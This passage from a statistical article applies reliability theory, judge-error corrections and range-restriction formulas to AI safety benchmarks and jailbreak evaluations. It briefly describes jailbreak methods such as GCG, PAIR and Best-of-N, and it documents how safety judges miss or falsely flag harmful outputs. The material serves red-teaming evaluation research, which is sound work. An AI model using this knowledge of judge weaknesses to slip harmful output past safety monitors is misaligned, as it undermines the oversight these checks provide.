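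σ²(model) + σ²(item) + σ²(judge) + σ²(model × item) + σ²(model × judge) + σ²(item × judge) + σ²(remainder).

The first three parts are differences between models, between easy and hard items, and between lenient and strict judges. The next three are interactions. A model may do unusually well on particular items, a judge may favour particular models, and judges may disagree about particular items. The remainder includes chance variation between runs. Researchers have to run each model on each item more than once to separate that variation from the interaction between models and items.

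A study that estimates these parts is a G-study. An analyst can then carry out a D-study, which uses the estimates to predict how reliable a planned evaluation would be. With nᵢ items and nⱼ judges, the error variance in a ranking of models is

σ²(model × item)/nᵢ + σ²(model × judge)/nⱼ + σ²(remainder)/(nᵢnⱼ).

The reliability of the ranking is σ²(model) divided by the sum of σ²(model) and this error. *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a course from the National Council on Measurement in Education, distinguishes this relative error from absolute error, which matters when someone compares a score with a fixed threshold. A judge who marks every model down equally does not change the ranking but could make a safe model miss a 95% pass mark. Absolute error therefore also includes the variance between items divided by the number of items, the variance between judges divided by the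 number of judges, and the variance of the item-judge interaction divided by the product of the two numbers.

Suppose a G-study produced these made-up estimates: 0.010 for models, 0.050 for items, 0.004 for judges, 0.040 for model × item, 0.002 for model × judge, 0.010 for item × judge and 0.080 for the remainder. The table gives the reliability of three possible designs.

| Design | For ranking models | For comparing scores with a threshold |
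|---|---|---|
| 100 items, one judge | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 400 items, one judge | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 100 items, four judges | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The second and third designs need the same number of verdicts, but adding judges helps much more than adding items here, because adding items does not average out a judge's preferences among models.

The same data from the 100-item design with one judge can give a third reliability, besides 0.76 and 0.56. If the analyst cares only about that judge's verdicts, perhaps because a regulation specifies the judge, then its tendency to favor particular models counts as true variance, and the reliability for ranking is 0.91. An analyst correcting a correlation should use 0.91 if the conclusion concerns that judge alone and 0.76 if it should hold for other judges too. The 0.56 applies only if different models were tested on different items and scored by different judges,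 which often happens when the scores come from separate publications.

Messing ran a study of this kind on safety judgments. Four models responded to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, which gave 141 responses after three exclusions. Three language models then each judged every response eight times under every combination of five wordings of the judging instructions and three randomness settings, which gave 50,760 verdicts. The largest part of the variance, 43.9%, came from judges disagreeing about particular responses. Wording and the randomness setting each accounted for less than 5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that doesn't need judges, the largest part (43.4%) came from differences between items.

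The low figure for wording applies only to the judge's instructions. Each model answered each prompt once, so the study can't show how much the models' own answers would change if somebody reworded a harmful request. A language model wrote the five wordings as paraphrases, so they may be more alike than wordings by different people. The 43.9% also depends on the choice of judges and on whether the analysis uses probabilities or log-odds. About 94% of the responses were safe, and the figure rises to 87% with log-odds. In a further check with three sets of judges, it ranged from 24% to 61%, and the 24% came from the original set.

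The advice to use several judges and wordings is more stable than the percentages. Messing projects that, compared with one judge and one wording, using three of each on the same 141 responses would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design costs 120 times as much and cuts the error by only another 3%. These projections concern random disagreement. If all three judges make the same mistake, averaging their verdicts won't remove it, and no reliability coefficient will detect it.

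### Variance in a leaderboard of more than 4,000 models

The largest application of generalizability theory to AI benchmarks concerns capabilities rather than safety. Hardy and colleagues analyzed over 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. Its six benchmarks cover instruction following, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variance in scores. The contributor who submitted the model accounted for 8.6%, the model's architecture for 4.2%, and its type of deployment, such as chat tuning, for 1.9%. Interactions among these factors accounted for 27%, and the remaining 15% was residual variance.

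Whether any of this is error depends on the research question. Differences in difficulty don't affect a ranking if every model takes all six benchmarks. Differences between contributors probably reflect their training data, computing budgets and tuning methods. Hardy and colleagues point out that these differences are useful to someone studying training methods but noise to someone comparing architectures.

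They also give a formula for the reliability of a ranking by average score. The formula treats stable differences between models as true variance and divides all variance that depends on the benchmark by the number of benchmarks. Their published percentages imply a reliability of about 0.85 for an average over all six benchmarks and 0.48 for a single one. But if an analyst picked one model to represent each architecture, the same average would have a reliability of only about 0.13 as a measure of architecture. These figures are rough because many combinations of architecture, contributor and deployment type have few or no models.

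The leaderboard data also show what measurement problems can do to a regression slope. Hardy and colleagues estimated how fast scores rise with model size, and how much that slope varies between benchmarks, contributors, architectures and deployment types. They calculated the slope's reliability as

β²/(β² + variance of the slope),

where β is the average slope. The result was 0.53, which means that the slope varies about as much as its own average size. When they separated out a general ability shared by all six benchmarks, the reliability of its slope was 0.97. It would be a mistake to conclude that removing noise raised the reliability from 0.53 to 0.97. The higher figure describes how little the slope changed across repeated samples of items, after controls for contributor and deployment, so it leaves out much of the variation behind the lower one. Hardy and colleagues themselves warn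 that the two aren't directly exchangeable.

Ranking the models by this general ability instead of their average score mostly preserved the order, with a rank correlation of 0.86. About 90% of models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model stayed in the top 1%. Hardy and colleagues attribute these changes to noise in the leaderboard, but some probably arise because general ability and average score are different quantities. Either way, high reliability across thousands of models is weak evidence that the best few are ranked correctly, and these are often the models that matter for dangerous capabilities.

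### Reliability statistics for judges

Many evaluators now calculate reliability statistics for language-model judges. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that some of these statistics mostly describe the responses the judge happened to score.

Zhu wrote a ten-claim checklist for each of 15 science questions and constructed 210 short answers that contained some of the claims and not others, so the correct verdicts were certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which claims each answer contained. On the 180 answers with usable output, it misjudged 4.72% of the claims. Nearly all of its errors were lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the absent claims and rejected 0.1% of the present ones.

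The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, estimates a test's reliability from how consistently its items rank the test-takers. Here the answers are the test-takers and the claims are the items. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so a judge that made no mistakes would have had almost the same KR-20 as this one.

The near-perfect match was partly luck. The judge's errors clustered in particular answers, which raised the coefficient. The same number of scattered errors would have lowered it to about 0.47. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, Zhu also raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers differ more in how many claims they contained. KR-20 has no term for the judge, because a single judge with a single set of instructions gives no information about how verdicts vary between judges.

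Using the wrong coefficient could seriously distort a correction for attenuation. Dividing by the square root of 0.5223 would raise a correlation by 38%. The judge's total scores correlated at 0.921 with the correct totals, so correcting for the judge's errors alone would raise the correlation by about 9%, assuming those errors are unrelated to the other measure. The rest of the 38% corrects for the choice of claims, which is appropriate if the ten claims are a sample from a larger set that the analyst cares about.

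Zhu found similar problems with two statistics that look like the accuracy of a pass-or-fail decision. The judge's actual accuracy was between 0.90 and 0.96, depending on the pass mark. A perfect judge would score only 0.54 to 0.68 on the dependability index, which is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark. It would score 0.75 to 0.85 on Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which estimates whether a result would hold over a wider set of claims.

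A good judge can fall below a fixed reliability cutoff if the responses are all of similar quality. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses such a cutoff in testing whether judges give stable ratings when their instructions contain typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. It treats a reliability above 0.7 as acceptable and a low value as evidence that the model lacks a fundamental capability to judge. Zhu recommends reporting the judge's error rates against correct verdicts, and listing beside any reliability coefficient the value that a perfect judge would get on the same responses. Zhu's experiment involved only one judge and a fairly simple task, but the formula for KR-20 has no term for the judge, whatever the judge or task.

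### When the correction gives wrong answers

The correction can produce impossible values. If two benchmarks with reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.60 correlate at 0.70, the corrected correlation is 1.08. Sampling error may have made the observed correlation too high, or the analyst may have underestimated the reliabilities. Schumacker advises reporting 1.0. This is reasonable for a single result, but a meta-analyst who reduces values above 1 to 1 before averaging, without adjusting the low ones, will bias the average downward.

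A value above 1 can also be a sign that the errors on the two benchmarks are related, which is more serious because the correction then makes things worse. Suppose the true correlation between two benchmarks is 0.30 and their reliabilities are again 0.70 and 0.60. The same language model judges both, and its preferences among models give the errors a correlation of 0.50. The observed correlation is

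0.30 × √(0.70 × 0.60) + 0.50 × √(0.30 × 0.40) = 0.37.

The correction raises the observed correlation to 0.57, almost twice the true value, so the uncorrected figure was closer. The best remedy is to have different judges score the two benchmarks, though this helps only if the judges don't share the same preferences. A bias towards whichever response comes first is easier to catch, and Stanford AIMS Lab suggests testing for it by swapping the order of the two responses.

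Reliability also depends on how much the tested models differ. If a benchmark has a standard error of three points and the models' true scores have a standard deviation of ten, its reliability is 100/109, or 0.92. Among leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of two, the same benchmark's reliability is 4/13, or 0.31. An analyst who applied the 0.92 from a broad leaderboard to a study of leading models would correct far too little.

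It is safer to carry over the standard error and recalculate the reliability from the spread of scores in each study. But the standard error also changes with the level of performance. On 100 yes-or-no items of similar difficulty, it is five points for a model that passes half of them and 1.7 points for a model that passes 97%. The smaller error doesn't make the test better at separating strong models, because their scores also bunch together near the maximum.

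### Objections from psychologists

Schmidt and Hunter argued in 1999 that researchers should routinely correct for attenuation when they test theories. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2002) replied in *True scores, latent variables, and constructs* that a corrected correlation is only a correlation between true scores, not between constructs, the attributes that researchers want to study. True scores exist for any procedure that produces numbers. For example, the sum of a model's refusal rate and its chess rating would have a true score but would not correspond to any single attribute.

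Borsboom and Mellenbergh add that researchers can't use the classical model to tell whether a test measures one thing or several, which limits what they can conclude from a corrected correlation. For example, because HarmBench includes copyright items, correcting its scores for random error would give a more accurate correlation for a mixture of refusal and memory. Borsboom and Mellenbergh recommend making corrections with modern test theory, where the researcher specifies how an attribute produces the responses and checks whether the data fit.

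Schmidt, Le and Oh (2013) accept that the correction assumes a linear relation between true scores and construct scores, which may not hold. The correction can still be useful, because random error weakens correlations even between well-designed tests, and meta-analysts often have only published correlations, from which they can't fit more detailed models. But evidence that each test measures the intended attribute should come first, and many safety benchmarks have little such evidence.

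In 2000, Kevin Murphy and Richard DeShon raised a different objection, to using agreement between supervisors to estimate the reliability of job ratings. They argued that supervisors aren't interchangeable. Two supervisors may disagree because they see different parts of an employee's work rather than because of random error, and they may agree because they share a bias rather than because their ratings are accurate. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones replied that an opinion peculiar to one supervisor is still error if the goal is to measure the employee's performance.

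Either position can make sense for AI judges, depending on why they disagree. If two judges apply the same definition of harm and one misreads some responses, the disagreement is error, and correcting for it is reasonable. If one judge counts general information about explosives as harmful and the other counts only usable instructions, they are measuring different quantities. Correcting for that disagreement would treat it as noise, and the corrected correlation would describe an average of the two definitions, which nobody chose to measure.

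In 2014 James LeBreton and colleagues criticized the size of the corrections. Personnel researchers often assume a reliability of 0.52 for supervisors' ratings. Correcting for this raises a test's correlation with job performance by 39% and nearly doubles the share of variance in performance that the test appears to explain. LeBreton and colleagues argued that much of the apparent progress in predicting performance came from such corrections rather than from better tests. They thought researchers should doubt ratings this unreliable.

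The usual reply is that the corrected correlation describes the relationship between the attributes, while the uncorrected one describes the relationship between the measures. For practical decisions, Hunter and Schmidt correct for error in the outcome but not in the test, because an employer has to use the test as it is. A regulator who uses a benchmark to predict harmful incidents is in the same position. If the benchmark has a reliability of 0.70, the incident measure has a reliability of 0.60, and they correlate at 0.42, the relevant figure is 0.42/√0.60, or 0.54. The fully corrected 0.65 would overstate how well the regulator can predict incidents, because the regulator cannot observe the models' true benchmark scores.

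## Judge errors in measured attack success rates

Even random mistakes by a judge bias the measured attack success rate, unless false alarms and misses are equal in number. When few responses are harmful, the judge has many more harmless responses to get wrong, so false alarms usually outnumber misses.

A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes. Its precision is the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. Suppose a system gives 1,000 responses, of which 50 are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. It flags 45 of the harmful responses and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. The observed success rate is 14%, though the true rate is 5%, and the judge's precision is only 32%. The judge overestimates the success rate even though it is equally likely to misclassify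 a harmful response and a harmless one.

Judge errors also distort comparisons between systems. Suppose the same judge measures a 14% attack success rate for a system whose true rate is 5%, and 22% for one whose true rate is 15%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8, and the ratio falls from 3 to about 1.6.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. The flagged responses are a mixture of harmful responses that the judge caught and harmless ones that it misread, so on average

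observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The numerator is the observed rate minus the judge's false positive rate. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to harm. The table applies the formula to an observed rate of 30% and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90.

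| Specificity | Corrected rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 29% | 88% |
| 0.90 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.80 | 14% | 43% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 0% |

With a specificity of 0.70, the judge would flag 30% of the responses from a system that never did anything harmful, so the corrected rate is zero at any sensitivity. Sensitivity affects the other corrected rates in the table. At a specificity of 0.80, lowering sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.70 would raise the corrected rate to 20%.

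The correction can also raise a rate. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared an automated judge, made up of three evaluators, with human labels on 600 responses. The judge flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses but missed 23.6% of the successful attacks. With those error rates, an observed attack success rate of 30% is corrected to 37%.

An observed rate below the judge's false-alarm rate produces a negative estimate. This can happen by chance, or because the analyst assumed the wrong specificity for the judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, sets such estimates to zero. That is sensible in a single report, but doing it before averaging in a meta-analysis will push the average up.

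No formula can correct the measured rate if the judge flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge found no defects in a batch of conversations with AI agents handling transactions, but human reviewers confirmed 23. The corrected rate is zero if the judge's specificity is perfect and negative otherwise.

### How uncertainty about the judge enters the interval

Researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have labelled, and those estimates contain sampling error of their own. Write p for the observed rate, θ for the corrected rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

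[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where n is the number of responses the judge scored, m₀ the number of harmless responses with human labels and m₁ the number of harmful ones.

Suppose a judge flags 30% of 1,000 responses, and its specificity and sensitivity are both estimated at 0.90 from 100 harmless and 100 harmful labelled responses. The usual 95% interval for the uncorrected rate is 27% to 33%. The corrected rate is 25%, with an interval of 21% to 29% if the analyst treats the judge's error rates as known exactly. Including the uncertainty in those error rates widens the interval to 18% to 32%. Running the judge on a million more responses would narrow this only to about 19% to 31%, because most of the uncertainty is about the judge. About two thirds of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, so when harm is uncommon it helps to devote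 more of the labelling effort to harmless responses.

The correction multiplies the variance of this result by nearly six. In a meta-analysis that weights studies by precision, the study would therefore receive about a sixth of the weight it would receive based on its uncorrected interval.

A bootstrap is an alternative to the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* redraws the data 10,000 times, each time also redrawing the judge's sensitivity and specificity and applying the correction. The spread of the corrected results gives the interval.

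### An audit of safety judges

All this assumes that we know how often safety judges are wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit posted in March 2026, tried to measure this for scoring attacks, the task researchers use these judges for most.

The researchers drew 100 requests from HarmBench and used five methods to attack four open-weight models (Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27-B and Qwen-3-32B). Direct prompting samples many answers to the unaltered request. GCG appends an optimized string of characters, and GCG-REINFORCE also uses a judge's feedback to choose the string. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of the request and keeps the response that a judge rates as most likely to be harmful.

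A judge called StrongREJECT screened the responses, and people labelled only the ones it flagged. They rated each response from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. The ratings measured the model's willingness to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful.

The audit's abstract gives 6,642 labels, but its list of contributions gives 6,442. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers for another 4,272, which adds up to 6,642. The abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety* at the 2026 ICML conference also gives 6,642.

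The share rated harmful matters more. The audit reports "harmful (1437, 78%) and harmless (5205, 22%)", but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. It also reports that the number of responses falls steadily from rating 1 to rating 5, so the top three ratings can't hold more than 60% of the responses, which rules out 78%. The harmful share is therefore almost certainly 22%, and so is StrongREJECT's overall precision on these data.

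The researchers then tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3) on 2,746 of the labelled responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their average accuracy was 57% according to the text but 53% according to a figure caption. HarmBench's classifier was right about 45% of the responses to direct prompting from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27-B. Moving a judge's threshold for harm didn't solve the problem. On Llama's responses, the chance that JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

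These results are bad, but the coin-flip comparison applies only to hard cases. The screening removed the plain refusals, which judges seldom get wrong, and one judge had already misclassified every remaining harmless response as harmful. The judges' accuracy would be higher on the full output of the attacks.

### Rescaling success rates by precision

The audit corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. In its main example, best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. False alarms would inflate the success rate of this kind of attack because it samples many responses to each request and succeeds if the judge flags any of them. If a judge with a specificity of 0.99 scores 100 harmless responses to one request, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one.

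Multiplying the observed attack success rate by the judge's precision removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful responses that the judge missed. For the judge in the table with a specificity of 0.90, an observed rate of 30% times a precision of 75% gives 22.5%, but the true rate is 25%. Getting the true rate also requires dividing by sensitivity, which can't be estimated for StrongREJECT from the audit because nobody labelled the responses that it didn't flag as harmful.

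Suppose StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses and 220 of those are labeled harmful. If none of the other 9,000 are harmful, the true rate is 2.2% and the sensitivity is 100%. If 5% of them are harmful, the true rate is 6.7% and the sensitivity is 33%. The labels on flagged responses are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to compute the full Rogan–Gladen correction. They do give a sensitivity and specificity for the other four judges, but only among responses that StrongREJECT flagged.

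The researchers left the 9,000 unflagged responses unlabelled because nearly all of them were harmless and the labelling budget was limited. Labelling a small random sample would still have put a useful bound on the true rate. If people had read 300 of these responses, chosen at random, and found nothing harmful, the researchers could have been about 95% confident that less than 1% of the unflagged responses were harmful, which would put the true rate between 2.2% and 3.1%.

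Multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision for a single response is also wrong when an attack produces many flagged responses to the same request. With a precision of 22% and independent errors, five flagged responses would include at least one harmful one 71% of the time. A judge's errors on one request are probably related, so the real figure would be lower. The audit sensibly recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

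### Why one accuracy figure does not transfer

HarmBench's classifier looks much better in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), which tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The classifier was right 88.3% of the time on the set that included refusals. An analyst correcting another study that used this classifier could use either this figure or the audit's 45%, but neither is necessarily right for that study.

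Part of the problem is that a judge's accuracy depends on the share of harmful responses, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Accuracy equals the true rate of harmful responses times sensitivity, plus the remaining share times specificity. In Mu's other set, 73 of 330 responses were successful attacks. The JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate on this set, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were successful attacks. A judge that labelled every response a failed attack would have been 78% accurate.

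Mu's figures imply a sensitivity of about 0.75 and a specificity of about 0.88. If these stayed the same but only 2% of responses were harmful, accuracy would rise to 88%, but precision would fall to 12% and the observed success rate would be 13%. A meta-analyst therefore needs a study to report its judge's sensitivity and specificity, not just its accuracy.

A judge's sensitivity and specificity depend on which responses it reads, although they don't depend on the share of harmful responses in this way. *AI Security Leaderboard* found that its judge missed 33% of successful attacks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. If the false-alarm rate were 2.3% in both, an observed attack success rate of 30% would correspond to a true rate of 43% in biology and 32% in cybersecurity.

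Observed rates sometimes show that error rates borrowed from another study don't fit. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model judges tended to classify safe responses as unsafe. Across eight models, the observed rates were 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% under attack. Suppose an analyst corrected these with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 from another study. A judge with that specificity would flag 20% of the responses from a perfectly safe system, more than either observed rate, so the corrected rates would be −13% and −2%, which are impossible.

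Using the same judge error rates for different models is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models judge whether two other models had answered exam questions correctly. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.53 for those from Qwen 2.5. On mathematics questions, the two values were nearly equal. When Fiedler applied one model's error rates to both models, one biology comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

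A low J makes such mistakes worse because the formula divides by J. For a system that does nothing harmful, overestimating specificity by five percentage points produces a corrected rate of 6% if the analyst's J is 0.80, and 25% if it is 0.20.

### Agreement between judges

Some researchers check a judge against other judges, which is cheaper than hiring people. *FUSE* shows how much the result depends on what the judges are scoring. Its main judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated chemical and biological conversations on two 100-point scales. The defense scale measures how well a model resists escalating pressure, and the harm scale measures how usable its dangerous answers are.

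Five other judges rescored some of the material. Their rank correlations with the main judge on defense were above 0.79 for four judges and 0.64 for the fifth. On harm, they ranged from 0.42 to 0.58. GPT-4o-mini scored the harm of answers from GPT models 7.9 points above the other judges' average, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points above for other developers' models.

Three experts then scored 50 conversations and 50 answers without seeing the judge's scores. They agreed closely with each other on both scales, with intraclass correlations (1 is perfect agreement) of 0.91 for defense and 0.85 for harm. Subjectivity is therefore unlikely to explain the low agreement between judges on harm.

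| | Defense | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between main judge and experts | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Main judge's average score minus experts' | +23.8 | +18.4 |

The same judge scored both defense and harm too high, so it overstated how safe the model was and also how dangerous its answers were. The gap in defense scores was 17 points on conversations the judge labeled safe and 40 on those it labeled unsafe, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct the scores. Comparing judges wouldn't have revealed these errors, because they agreed closely on defense. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same problem with yes-or-no verdicts, where the judges were almost unanimous but consistently wrong on several kinds of request.

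### Labelling a sample in every study

The safest remedy is for each study to have people label a random sample of its responses, including some that the judge passed. These labels alone give an unbiased estimate of the true rate, as people would judge it. With 200 labels and a true rate of 25%, the margin of error is about six percentage points.

Prediction-powered inference narrows that margin by combining the few human labels with the judge's verdicts on everything. In the form that Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, describe, the estimate for a yes-or-no outcome is

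human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate in the sample).

Suppose a judge flags 30% of 5,000 responses as harmful, and people label a random sample of 200 of them. In the sample, the judge flags 31% and people find 26% harmful. The estimate is 26% + λ(30% − 31%), which is 25% when λ = 1. This adjustment corrects for the sample having a slightly larger share of flagged responses than the full set. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge and leaves the estimate at 26%. Analysts usually choose the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance.

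At the best λ, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 and the true rate is 25%, ρ² is 0.57. The margin of error then falls from about six points to about four, and the 200 labels give the same precision as roughly 470 human labels alone. The same judge helps less when harm is rare. At a true rate of 2%, ρ² is only 0.12, and the 200 labels are equivalent to about 228.

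Emmenegger and colleagues also show how to borrow labels from related tasks, such as the same judge's evaluations of other models. In large samples, this helps only if the relation between judge and human scores is curved. The relation can't be curved when the judge's verdict has only two values, such as yes or no, so borrowing is useful mainly for judges that give graded scores.

Prediction-powered inference needs labels from the study being analyzed. If an analyst borrowed labels from a set in which half the responses were harmful, the judge's false alarms and misses in that set would cancel, the adjustment would be zero, and the estimate would stay at 30%. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the share of harmful responses differs between the two sets, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Fiedler's results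 show that sensitivity and specificity may differ between sets.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can also give an estimate no more precise than averaging the human labels directly. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models at predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than a plain average of the same number of human labels.

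A meta-analyst working from published rates often has no labels from the original studies and so can't use prediction-powered inference. If a study kept its responses, labelling a few hundred of them would help more than any error rate borrowed from elsewhere. If it didn't, the analyst can only apply the Rogan–Gladen formula over a range of plausible sensitivities and specificities, and should leave the study out if the corrected rates are too far apart to be useful.

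## Range restriction and the choice of reference population

Even with a perfect judge and no random error, the correlation between two measures depends on which models a study includes. If the models are much alike, the first measure varies too little to show how closely the second follows it, and the correlation comes out low. Psychologists call this range restriction. They correct for it by estimating the correlation in a reference population, the wider group they want to draw conclusions about.

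### Thorndike's formula

The statistician Karl Pearson published the basic correction in 1903. Personnel psychologists know it as Case II, from Robert Thorndike's 1949 book *Personnel Selection*:

corrected r = Ur / √(1 + (U² − 1)r²).

Here r is the correlation in the sample, and U is the standard deviation of the first measure in the reference population divided by its standard deviation in the sample.

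Suppose scores on a safety benchmark correlate at 0.30 with a measure of how safely models behave after release, and the scores in the sample have a standard deviation of 8 points. If the standard deviation in the reference population is 10 points, U, the ratio of the reference standard deviation to the sample standard deviation, is 1.25 and the corrected correlation is 0.375/1.025, or 0.37. If the reference standard deviation is 16 points, U is 2 and the corrected correlation is 0.53.

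The formula assumes linearity and equal scatter. Linearity means that one straight line relates outcomes to scores across the whole reference population. Equal scatter means that outcomes vary around that line by the same amount at every score. In the sample, the line accounts for a share r² of the variance in outcomes and the scatter for the other 1 − r². Multiplying the spread of scores by U multiplies the line's part by U² and leaves the scatter alone, so the line's share becomes

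U²r² / (U²r² + 1 − r²).

The corrected correlation is the square root of this share.

If the regression line bends outside the sample's range, or the scatter around it changes there, the corrected correlation will be wrong, and the error can't be detected from the sample. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, notes that unequal scatter can make the formula overcorrect or undercorrect. According to *Have Standard Formulas Correcting Correlations for Range Restriction been Adequately Tested?*, even minor irregularities in the score distribution, such as skew, distort the result. Benchmark scores are often skewed because many models score near the maximum.

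The correction also magnifies sampling error. If the correlation of 0.30 comes from 50 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.55. With U = 2, the corrected interval runs from 0.09 to 0.80, even if U is known exactly.

For analysts who also correct for an unreliable outcome, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, advise correcting for reliability before range restriction if the reliability estimate comes from the same narrow sample. With an outcome reliability of 0.60 and U = 2, that order raises a correlation of 0.30 to 0.64, while the reverse order raises it to 0.69.

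### Direct and indirect restriction

Range restriction is direct when selection is based on scores on the measure itself and indirect when it is based on another variable related to the measure.

*Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991) illustrates both with 5,000 simulated cases in which a test correlates at 0.60 with performance. Among the half with the highest test scores, the correlation is only 0.398. The Case II correction raises this to 0.577, close to the true value. Among the top half on a different variable, which correlates at 0.90 with the test, the correlation between test and performance is 0.414. Case II raises this only to 0.540.

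A formula that includes the selection variable does better, giving 0.590. If x is the test, y is performance, z is the selection variable and V is the ratio of standard deviations for z, this formula (Thorndike's Case III) is

corrected r_xy = [r_xy + r_xz r_yz(V² − 1)] / √([1 + r_xz²(V² − 1)][1 + r_yz²(V² − 1)]).

It becomes Case II when z is the test itself. But z is seldom on record, because employers usually mix test scores with interviews and personal impressions and don't write down the combined score.

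Selection can also make the better of two tests look worse than the other. The next table comes from another of Dunbar and Linn's examples, in which the two tests correlate at 0.50 and the employer uses the first to decide whom to hire.

| Share of applicants hired | Correlation of the first test with performance | Correlation of the second test with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.45 |
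| Top 70% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Top 50% | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Top 30% | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Top 5% | 0.21 | 0.30 |

### How models enter a sample

Outside evaluators can usually test only the models that companies release. If a company holds back models because they score poorly on a safety benchmark, the range restriction on that benchmark is direct. If it holds back models because they are expensive to run or generally weak, the restriction is indirect, and its size depends on how strongly those qualities correlate with the safety score.

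The reversal in the table could therefore happen with safety benchmarks. If companies used one benchmark to decide which models to release, that benchmark could predict incidents among released models less well than one they had ignored. A researcher who compared the two might then recommend dropping the better benchmark.

The correction is harder to justify for release decisions than for hiring, where applicants who fail a test are rejected without being changed. Developers often train a failed model further, perhaps on material much like the test, and then test it again. Thorndike's formula assumes that the line relating scores to harm is the same for released models as for the original candidates. That assumption is false if the extra training raises the model's score from 85 to 95 but doesn't change how often it causes harm.

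Many researchers also study only frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.30 among frontier models. Scores on the first benchmark have a standard deviation of 5 points among these models and 15 points in a collection that runs from very small to very large models. U is then 3, and the formula predicts a correlation of 0.69 in the wider collection.

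A study of the wider collection has the opposite problem if its readers care about frontier models, because its sample varies more than the population of interest. The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* calls this range enhancement. In principle the same formula corrects for it, with U below 1. In the example, U = 1/3 turns 0.69 back into 0.30.

The reverse correction can be badly wrong, because mixing model sizes can create a correlation that exists within neither size. For example, a sample might contain equal numbers of small and large models. Within each group, scores on two benchmarks are unrelated, but the large models average three within-group standard deviations higher on both. Across the whole sample, the benchmarks correlate at 0.69. An analyst who used Case II to estimate the correlation among the large models would get 0.47, although the true value is zero. The formula fails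 because the regression line for the whole sample reflects the difference between the groups and doesn't hold within either one.

The choice of reference population affects how to read evidence that two benchmarks measure the same attribute. A high correlation across models of all sizes may show only that larger models do better on both. Someone choosing between two frontier models needs the correlation among frontier models, and the most reliable way to get it is to calculate it from frontier models alone.

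### When the test runs out of room

Saturation looks like range restriction because the scores hardly vary in either case. But under range restriction the models in the sample are alike, whereas a saturated test is too easy to show the differences between models, which may be large.

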